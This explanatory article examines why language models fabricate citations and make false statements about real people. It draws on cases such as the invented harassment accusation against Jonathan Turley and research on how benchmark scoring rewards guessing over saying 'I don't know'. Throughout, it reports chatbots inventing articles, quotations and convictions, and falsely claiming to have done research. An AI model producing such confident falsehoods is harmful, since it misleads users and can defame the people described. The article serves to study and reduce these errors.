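# Fabricated Citations and False Statements About People in the Output of Language Models

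## What counts as a fabricated citation or a false statement about a person

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text on almost any subject, and some of it is false. The falsehoods include citations to works that do not exist and untrue statements about real people. In the spring of 2023, a single answer about Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, contained both.

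Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, was studying who is responsible when chatbots generate false information. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspaper articles. In the fourth example, which Turley (2023) reproduces in *Defamed by ChatGPT*, a former student at Georgetown University Law Center accuses Turley of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. The example includes a quotation about the complaint, attributed to The Washington Post of March 21, 2018.

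Turley has never taught at Georgetown or gone to Alaska with students, and he says that nobody has ever accused him of harassment. The Washington Post looked for the article and did not find it. Its report, *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), mentions only one story from that month, in which Turley talks about a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Volokh concluded that three of the five examples appeared to be false. Those three cited nonexistent articles from the Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times.

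The invented article made the invented accusation believable. The newspaper's name, the date and the quotation made an otherwise unexplained claim about a stranger look like one that a reporter and an editor had already checked. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh warns that users may trust such results "precisely because of the presence of the quotes".

The following week, the Post's reporters asked two chatbots Volokh's question. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing repeated the accusation, and its sources included an op-ed in which Turley had called it false. In December 2024, Turley wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that for more than a year ChatGPT had returned an error to people who asked about him by name. He took this to mean that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had blocked his name instead of correcting the false accusation.

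Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) dismisses the episode, treating the accusation as obvious nonsense from the start. The request for five scandals with quotations arguably left little room for an answer with only two, but Volokh had got a similar result from a milder question a few weeks earlier. He asked ChatGPT what accusations a man he calls R.R. had faced. R.R. had faced one, because Volokh and a co-author had publicly accused him of a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. ChatGPT added that he had pleaded guilty in 2019, but Volokh could find no record of any prosecution.

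When Volokh asked for the source, ChatGPT's next answer changed the date of the plea to 2018 and added a second crime. Later answers supplied dated quotations attributed to The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post. Some mentioned "further research", although that version of ChatGPT could not search the internet. Asking a chatbot where it got a claim is a poor check because the same process produces both the claim and the reply. Volokh later ran a test on his own name and reported on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that an ordinary series of questions had led to false claims with invented quotations.

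### Training, cutoff and grounding

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns language patterns from a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations, which Kalai and colleagues define as plausible falsehoods. The same probabilities determine both facts and phrasing, and writing a sentence this way includes no step that checks it against a record.

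The training text also ends at a date called the training cutoff. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) list the cutoffs that developers gave for three models: October 2024 for GPT-5, January 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they were designing their test in March 2026, GPT-5's cutoff was about seventeen months old. These dates are approximate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives August 2025 as the date up to which Sonnet 4.6's knowledge is most reliable, and January 2026 as the cutoff for its training data as a whole.

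The usual remedy is grounding, in which the system adds documents or search results to the model's input and the model answers from them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) write in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that this tends to reduce inaccurate responses and lets the system show its sources. The model's training still matters, though. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave all three models web search and asked for bibliographic entries, the models got 92.7% of the details right for heavily cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap to reliance on memory. But they also found that GPT-5 did worse on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, even though its training cutoff precedes both years. Slow search indexes probably explain part of the gap.

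When a model is given a document, its answer can contradict the document or real-world facts. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the supplied text and "factuality" for agreement with real-world facts. Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the input or go beyond it, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or, in some definitions, with reality.

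A true statement can still count as a hallucination if the text supplied to the model does not support it. In an example from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks what the document says, and the model answers Paris. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, apply the same rule when they test whether signs of uncertainty reveal errors. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of an employee's file, and the summary includes a degree that the employee holds but the file never mentions. The statement is true, but the manager could not confirm it from the file.

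Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues argue that this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It seems to count as a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' broader definition, because it is plausible and false. An outdated statement about a person is false under either definition. The narrower definition is useful to developers because the two kinds of error have different remedies. Teaching a model to say that it does not know reduces hallucinations but adds no new facts, whereas search results can add them.

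### How citations go wrong

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the authors, the year or the identifier. An unsupported citation gets every detail right, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for.

The first two can appear in the same list. Jeff Hancock, a misinformation researcher at Stanford, used GPT-4o to write the citation list for a legal filing. According to infoDOCKET, it had two citations to sources that did not exist and one with the wrong authors.

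A larger collection comes from 53 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, identified 100 citations in them as probable hallucinations, and Ansari (2026) sorted these in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented. One is an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", attributed to a real journal. Another 27 mixed real and invented details. One of these cites a real paper on multistep reasoning but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year.

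Four more had a valid identifier that belonged to a different paper. Ansari rates these very hard to detect, because a reader who clicks the link finds a real paper and may not check further. Another invented reference had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, and Ansari suspects that a model learned it from there. A reference's appearance in another bibliography is therefore weak evidence that the work exists.

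Ansari's percentages almost necessarily leave out unsupported citations. GPTZero's tool flags references that it cannot match to the web or to academic databases, so a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain would pass. Bing's use of Turley's op-ed is an error of this kind. Detecting such errors requires checking the text of the source, which is difficult when it is behind a paywall. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on a test set of 6,350 miscitations, verification was nearly perfect for accessible sources but fell to between 66% and 80% for paywalled ones.

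Corrupted and fabricated citations can be hard to tell apart. Another citation in Ansari's collection names nine authors who did publish together in 2020, but the title, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. It could be a damaged reference to their real paper or an invented paper under their names. Ansari classifies it as corrupted. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find the work and the reference contains demonstrably invented details. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, is stricter and counts any reference whose title has no exact or canonical match, even if the title is a real one with a single technical term swapped for a related one. Any published rate of "hallucinated references" depends a good deal on which of these rules the study used.

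### How statements about people go wrong

Some false statements describe events that never happened. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) records that ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false claim that a court had found Mark Lemley, one of the paper's co-authors, liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

A conflation attaches facts about one person to another. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI-generated search summary that, according to his statement of claim, listed convictions for sexual assault and other offences. CKOM, a Canadian broadcaster, reports that a First Nation near Halifax cancelled one of his concerts because of the summary and later apologised. The technology site Gadget Review, a weak source, attributes the error to confusion with a convicted man who has the same last name. Conflations often involve a shared name, but they don't require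 one. Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. Nieman Lab (2024) attributes this to his name appearing repeatedly in the training text near the vocabulary of those trials.

Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish fabricated citation details, which have no source, from substituted ones, which belong to a different real work or to another version of the same work. Substitution is closely analogous to conflation. It suggests retrieval of the wrong record, and roughly the same is true of MacIsaac's summary if Gadget Review is right.

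An outdated fact was once correct. For instance, a model with a cutoff in October 2024 could still list an employer that someone left in 2025. An inference presented as fact is based on something real but goes beyond what it supports. In a lawsuit that Volokh describes in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Grybniak objects to output from Google's AI and xAI's chatbot Grok. The securities provisions at issue in his case neither require nor establish fraudulent intent, but the output allegedly described the findings as fraud.

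Every one of these errors leaves something intact that a quick look will confirm, so each needs its own check.

| Error | What survives a quick look | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The format, a fitting title, sometimes a working link | Look for the work in the journal's, court's or newspaper's own index |
| Corrupted citation | The work exists | Compare every detail with the publisher's record |
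| Unsupported citation | The whole reference is correct | Open the work and read the relevant passage |
| Invention | The person exists and the story suits their profession | Look for an independent record of the event |
| Conflation | The events happened, and the name may match | Match a second identifier, such as birth date, place or employer |
| Outdated fact | The statement was once true | Find a recent, dated source |
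| Inference presented as fact | The underlying document exists | Compare the wording with what the document establishes |

### Why the two belong together

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is both a fact about a person and a bibliographic reference. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama returned three different titles, from three different universities, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and years were wrong. Facts like this are specific and appear in few places, so a model has little training data to learn them from. A nearly correct answer doesn't help the reader, because a slightly wrong identifier leads nowhere or to another paper, and a near match of names leads to another person.

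The other connection is that readers tend to take a citation as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. Ding and colleagues had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got links taken at random from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, though that comparison rests on few answers.

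Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. Reference links again raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. But Ding and colleagues found that random links earned less trust than relevant ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that a link taken from someone else's question looks out of place, while an invalid link on the right subject does not. Fabricated citations are like these invalid links, since the model composes them to suit the topic.

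The claim and its source therefore need separate checks. Bing's answer about Turley cited a real article for a false accusation, and a model can also cite an invented reference for a true statement.

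## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, so "I don't know" would have been a correct answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

They attribute guessing to both stages of training. Pretraining produces guesses because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for a model to learn them. Post-training could teach models to say they do not know, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for doing so.

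### Writing text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues start by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models repeat them, but the assumption lets them show that clean text would not solve the problem.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats passages from its training text. Both are easy to build, but neither meets the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of a whole language, including sentences missing from the training text.

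Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements of some kind, such as every sentence that assigns a birthday to a person, into valid statements (V) and errors (E). In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to label each test statement as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half are random errors.

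A language model can do this without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They then prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for most facts. For example, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

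The factor of 2 comes from the case where the model, used as a judge, accepts a false statement. The |E| errors make up half the test and have equal weight, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model accepts only statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, so its probability of writing the accepted error is more than twice that error's weight in the test.

Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its own probability on statements it rejects. Only a little of this can fall on valid statements, because each one it rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are at most |V| of them. The rest must fall on errors.

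Pretraining tends to make δ small. It rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same number would improve the model's score, and training would tend to find that improvement. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because a model could achieve it by giving every statement the same probability, without knowing any language. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's predicted chances of rain match, on average, how often it rains.

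The bound also has to hold for models that make no errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, applies it to a model that always answers "I don't know". This model puts all its probability on one sentence that makes up only part of the training text. That pushes δ close to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

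### Facts that appear only once

The bound requires more errors when valid statements are harder to tell from invalid ones. A model can learn spelling because it follows rules, but birthdays follow no rules that a model could learn. In OpenAI's plain-language account of the paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that can learn to label millions of pet photos as cats or dogs, which no algorithm could do for the pets' birthdays.

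If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the true date is equally likely to be any of 365, whatever else the model has learned. A model that accepts 73 of those dates will reject the true one 80% of the time and accept 20% of the false ones. The test gives truths and errors equal weight, so the misclassification rate is the average of the two, 50%. Accepting more or fewer dates changes both rates but not their average. With err_iiv at one half, the bound implies that a calibrated model will get nearly every such birthday wrong.

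Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will face such a question. The chance that the next example will be something new is roughly the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once, which they call the singleton rate, or sr. If eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two other people, sr is 0.2, and roughly one new question in five will be about somebody the training text left out.

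The resulting theorem applies to facts whose answers are random and unrelated to one another. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here c is a question and E_c is the set of wrong answers to it, so min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know". N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term containing N allows for chance, since Turing's estimate is unreliable in a small sample.

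This example assumes a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong birthdays per person and N = 10^8 examples. The natural logarithm of N is 18.42, and the square root of N is 10,000.

err ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 − δ

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ

err ≥ 0.18 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday in at least about 18% of its responses. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, this minimum falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it disappears.

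Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this floor. It memorises every answer in its training text and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible dates, abstaining as often as the training text does. Its error rate in this example is at most about 20%. Country capitals, by contrast, all appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is near zero, the bound requires no errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

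The setting is simplified, because it allows only one way of writing each fact and assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in April 2026. It reports that experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

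### Why an obscure reference is like a birthday

Adam Kalai completed his dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. When asked about it, ChatGPT gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university and field are right, and the title sounds plausible. A model can infer these from other training text about Kalai and computer science dissertations. But it has to guess the exact title unless it has learned it from a page that gives it.

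A model is less likely to guess a paper's title correctly than a person's birthday, because a birthday has only 364 wrong answers and a title has an enormous number. A reference also contains other details that are hard to guess, including the year, volume, page numbers and identifier. The format of a reference and the names of well-known journals in a field are regular and easy to learn. This difference probably explains why a fabricated citation can look perfect and still be wrong in every detail a reader would use to find the work.

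But the singleton rate cannot fully explain bad citations. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues point out that publishing exists to publicise work. A typical article appears on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other articles' references. The singleton rate for published references should therefore be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

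They suggest that the model itself causes the errors. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, even when the titles appeared many times in its training text. They use trigram models to illustrate the general problem. These older language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If it has to complete both that sentence and the same sentence about a man, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

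The theorem therefore fits a thesis, a local newspaper article or a little-cited report much better than a famous paper. Imperfect storage seems to better explain errors in references to well-known works, and perhaps many corrupted citations, where part of a real record has survived.

### How grading rewards a guess

Several post-training methods do reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that many of the remaining ones survive because of how developers score the results.

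Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, and a model that abstains gets zero. However unsure a model is, some guess has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing conclusive.

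Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models rate answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a poor answer that does not help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with hallucinations.

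Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Measured by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

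Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Each question has a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect to score

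q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so a model scores highest on average by answering only when its confidence is above the target. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The first version of the 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the Nature version corrects it.

| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 1-in-365 guess | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance | Score of "I don't know" |
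|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.003 | +0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.995 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −1.00 | 0 |

The birthday guess is worth making only under ordinary grading. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving only if the target is below 0.8. A test can create the same incentives by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and t points for abstaining, where t is the target. With t = 0.75, "I don't know" would earn 0.75 points, while the birthday guess would still earn an average of 0.003.

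Earlier versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers, and students were told this in the instructions. Many hallucination tests also penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that the instructions given to the model seldom mention the penalty. Without that information, a cautious model and a bold one are simply acting on different assumptions about the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the widely used benchmarks to penalise errors and state the penalty, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

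No single penalty is right for every use. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which may not matter in casual use but matters a great deal when a hospital needs it to verify a patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

### Telling four models the rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four of the strongest models then available. They combined it with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first one. Otherwise it responds "I don't know".

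In the table, the shares of right and wrong answers come from questions that did not mention a scoring rule. The scores come from questions that included a reward for abstaining, equivalent to a one-point penalty. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Score under the stated rule, without and with the check |
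|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check removed about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers and about two thirds of the other models'. It raised all four models' scores under the stated rule but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

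But stating the rule did not make the models good at judging their own answers. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Grading may explain why models guess in general, but not why the same model abstains on one name and invents a biography for another. To explain that difference, researchers have looked at what happens inside the network.

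In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together do a particular job. According to Naru News' popular explainer *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), they found a circuit that produces "I don't know" and is active by default. A familiar name sets off a separate signal that turns this circuit off, which allows the model to answer. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the signal can still fire, and the model then makes up something plausible.

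Such a mechanism would make people with a modest public record especially vulnerable. A model is likely to abstain when asked about a complete stranger, and it has probably learned the main facts about a celebrity. People such as Adam Kalai fall in between. His name is on many research papers, but his birthday is probably on very few pages. Jonathan Turley, about whom ChatGPT invented a harassment complaint, is often in the news as a legal commentator. Name recognition may have suppressed abstention in both cases, but nobody has traced the circuits behind those answers.

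Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how confident it should be.

*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) describes 2025 work in which Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to recognising known and unknown entities. These tools separate a network's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret. Suslov also cites evidence that a model can hold a correct answer internally and still fail to produce it, so a wrong answer about a person does not prove that the fact was missing from the training text.

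Suslov's own experiment tested how well such internal signals reveal what a model has learned. He trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on invented biographies, each with details such as a birth year, a street address and a housemate's name. After training, the model correctly answered all 384 questions sampled from its training data. Suslov then trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether a question was about people in the training set, people he had left out, or a mixture.

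The classifiers were right in 67% to 69% of cases overall. A version that used only the activity produced by the question was right in 70% to 75% of cases when the training set contained all or none of the requested information. When the training set contained only some of it, which was again the hardest case, that version was right only about half the time.

Another classifier used the model's internal activity to sort its answers into reliable, questionable and without training evidence. It scored 74 to 75 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that counts each category equally, compared with 53 for a classifier that used only the text of the question and answer. At least in this small model, the internal activity contained information about reliability that did not show in the wording, which is usually all that someone checking a chatbot's answer has.

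### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, says in *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a November 2026 Georgia Tech article, that hallucinations are inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". But in OpenAI's account of the same research, Kalai and colleagues list the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain.

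The bound supports both statements once their conditions are clear. It applies to models that are calibrated, as measured by δ. Pretraining tends to produce such models, but post-training can make them less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

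A model that gives every answer it has learned and says "I don't know" to every question that its training text left unanswered makes no errors. In the birthday example, its δ would be about 0.20, because it abstains in the 20% or so of cases where the training distribution would have supplied a new fact. The lower bound on its error rate, 0.18 − δ, is then negative, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

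Such a model could still estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be correct. It might give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 and abstain because that probability is so low. It would no longer match the training text in how often it answers, but that seems a small loss for a user who wants reliable information.

The theory also covers only some of the false statements in the previous section. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has no separate notion of truth and treats as fact whatever the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that all the training text is valid. Its proof therefore does not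 cover a model that learns from outdated text and names a person's former employer as the current one, or one that repeats a rumour found on many websites, though the paper acknowledges that models copy errors from their training text.

### How much does grading explain?

The survey of benchmarks is easy to check, and it shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the problem the incentive causes. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but claims that they influence which models and methods developers choose. Developers do not choose by accuracy alone, however. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

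The four-model experiment also counts against a simple version of the theory. If models guessed only on the assumption that ordinary grading applied, telling them about a different rule should have stopped them. They abstained more in almost every case, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores under the harsher rules. Kalai and colleagues could reply that years of right-or-wrong grading have produced a tendency to guess that one instruction cannot undo. The models may also be unable to distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, as the work on familiar names suggests. Naru News mentions human preferences during post-training as another possible cause, and people may well prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

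A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of a model with ordinary grading and another with stated penalties, then comparing how often each hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues only changed the instructions and added a check, so their experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a method that reduces hallucinations, but not what a model would learn from that scoring.

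Existing results suggest that such training would involve trade-offs. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model further on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Suslov tried something closer to the proposed penalties by training one set of the added classifiers, rather than the language model itself, with an extra penalty for treating an unreliable answer as reliable. In the version without access to the model's weights, these classifiers became more accurate on questions about people missing from the training set and on mixed questions, but less accurate on questions about people the model had learned about. Overall performance stayed about the same.

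## Why statements about people go wrong even with web search or files

A model without documents has to answer questions about a person from memory, and it tends to guess when a fact appeared only once in its training text or not at all. Zhu (2026), in *PolitNuggets*, measured how much searching helps by having language models write biographies of 400 politicians. Zhu scored the biographies from 0 to 1, counting both the events they got right and the ones they missed. Four models working from memory scored between 0.15 and 0.25. With web search, the best system reached 0.78 for American politicians.

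Search prevents many fabrications but introduces other errors. A model given documents can attribute someone else's real career to a person, or describe a marriage that ended years ago as current, and cite a working link as its source.

### From the question to the answer

One of Zhu's test runs shows how the system answers a question such as "Who is Erik Solheim?" (Solheim is a former Norwegian environment minister who later led the United Nations Environment Programme.) One model plans the research and keeps a list of gaps, a second searches and saves relevant passages, and a third turns the results into a structured biography.

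The first query combined Solheim's name with his party's initials and the Norwegian words for "biography", "environment minister" and "born". These terms help exclude other people with the same name, but they have to come from the question or the model's memory. Zhu found that models that recalled more biographical facts without search also tended to do better with search, and suggests that memory helps them tell people apart and write better queries. A question about a private person often contains only a name, and the model has little to add.

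Many names are ambiguous even among notable people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and found that each matched 4.6 entries on average. *mimeo* (2026) presents a tool that turns an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents. Before starting its research, the tool runs one web search and has a model decide whether the name is ambiguous, because it could otherwise merge people who share a name, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If the name is ambiguous, the user picks the right person, or an unattended run stops.

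The search engine then returns pages that contain the name. Some may concern a namesake, and others may be out of date or false. Some systems judge a page by a short extract before they open it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for *Profiling for Pennies* to measure how much a stranger could learn about someone from public sources. A model rates each extract for relevance, new information and likely value, and the system opens only the pages that score above a threshold. Satire is hard to recognise from an extract, which may omit the name of the site and the most absurd parts of the article. A page can also repeat a rumour, and the model may then make a false statement about the person even if it summarises the page accurately.

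Next, the system has to decide which pages are about the right person. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) treats this as a long-standing difficulty. It describes software that looks for bad news about people as part of money-laundering checks. Older software compared clues such as dates, topics and other names in the article, but newer versions need labelled examples, which are scarce in this field. The framework instead uses a language model to judge the match, based on what the model learned in training. That probably works better for well-known people than for an unknown person who shares a name with an offender. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing over a Google summary that may have gone wrong at this stage.

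If the model receives pages about several people with the same name, it has to keep them apart while reading. Lee, Ye and Choi (*AmbigDocs*, 2024) gave models documents about different people who shared a name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan went to school. The models of the time often gave ambiguous answers or merged different people's details.

A model can misread even the right page. Given the sentence "Reed succeeded Cole, who resigned over false expense claims", it could wrongly report that Reed resigned over the claims. Errors and omissions seem more likely when documents are long. Zhu gave four models the results of the same searches in two forms, as selected passages of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and as whole pages of about 300,000. All four wrote worse biographies from the whole pages. For American politicians, the score of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell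 from 0.63 to 0.54.

In the last stage, the model combines its findings into one text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* shows that a model can mix true claims about different people with the same name into a biography of someone who does not exist. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately could approve the whole text.

The system also makes smaller errors. Its biography of Solheim has him starting at the UN Environment Programme in January 2016, but Zhu's reference record gives June. Six of the 13 jobs in that biography begin in January, so the system probably fills in January when a source gives only the year. Zhu's automatic evidence check still rated the entry as fully supported.

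### When the model gets a file

Giving the model a CV or a patient's chart means it doesn't have to search, which removes most of the risk of reading about the wrong person. But a file can mention several people, and the model can confuse them. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's labels with a research assistant's for 1,300 speakers in meeting transcripts. For 128 speakers, only the model produced a name, which the study counts as a potential hallucination. In one group of cases where the two names differed, 86% of the model's names appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had attached a real speaker's name to the wrong passage. A word search would find such a name and seem to confirm it. A model could similarly attribute a referee's job title in an application, or a parent's illness in a chart, to the wrong person.

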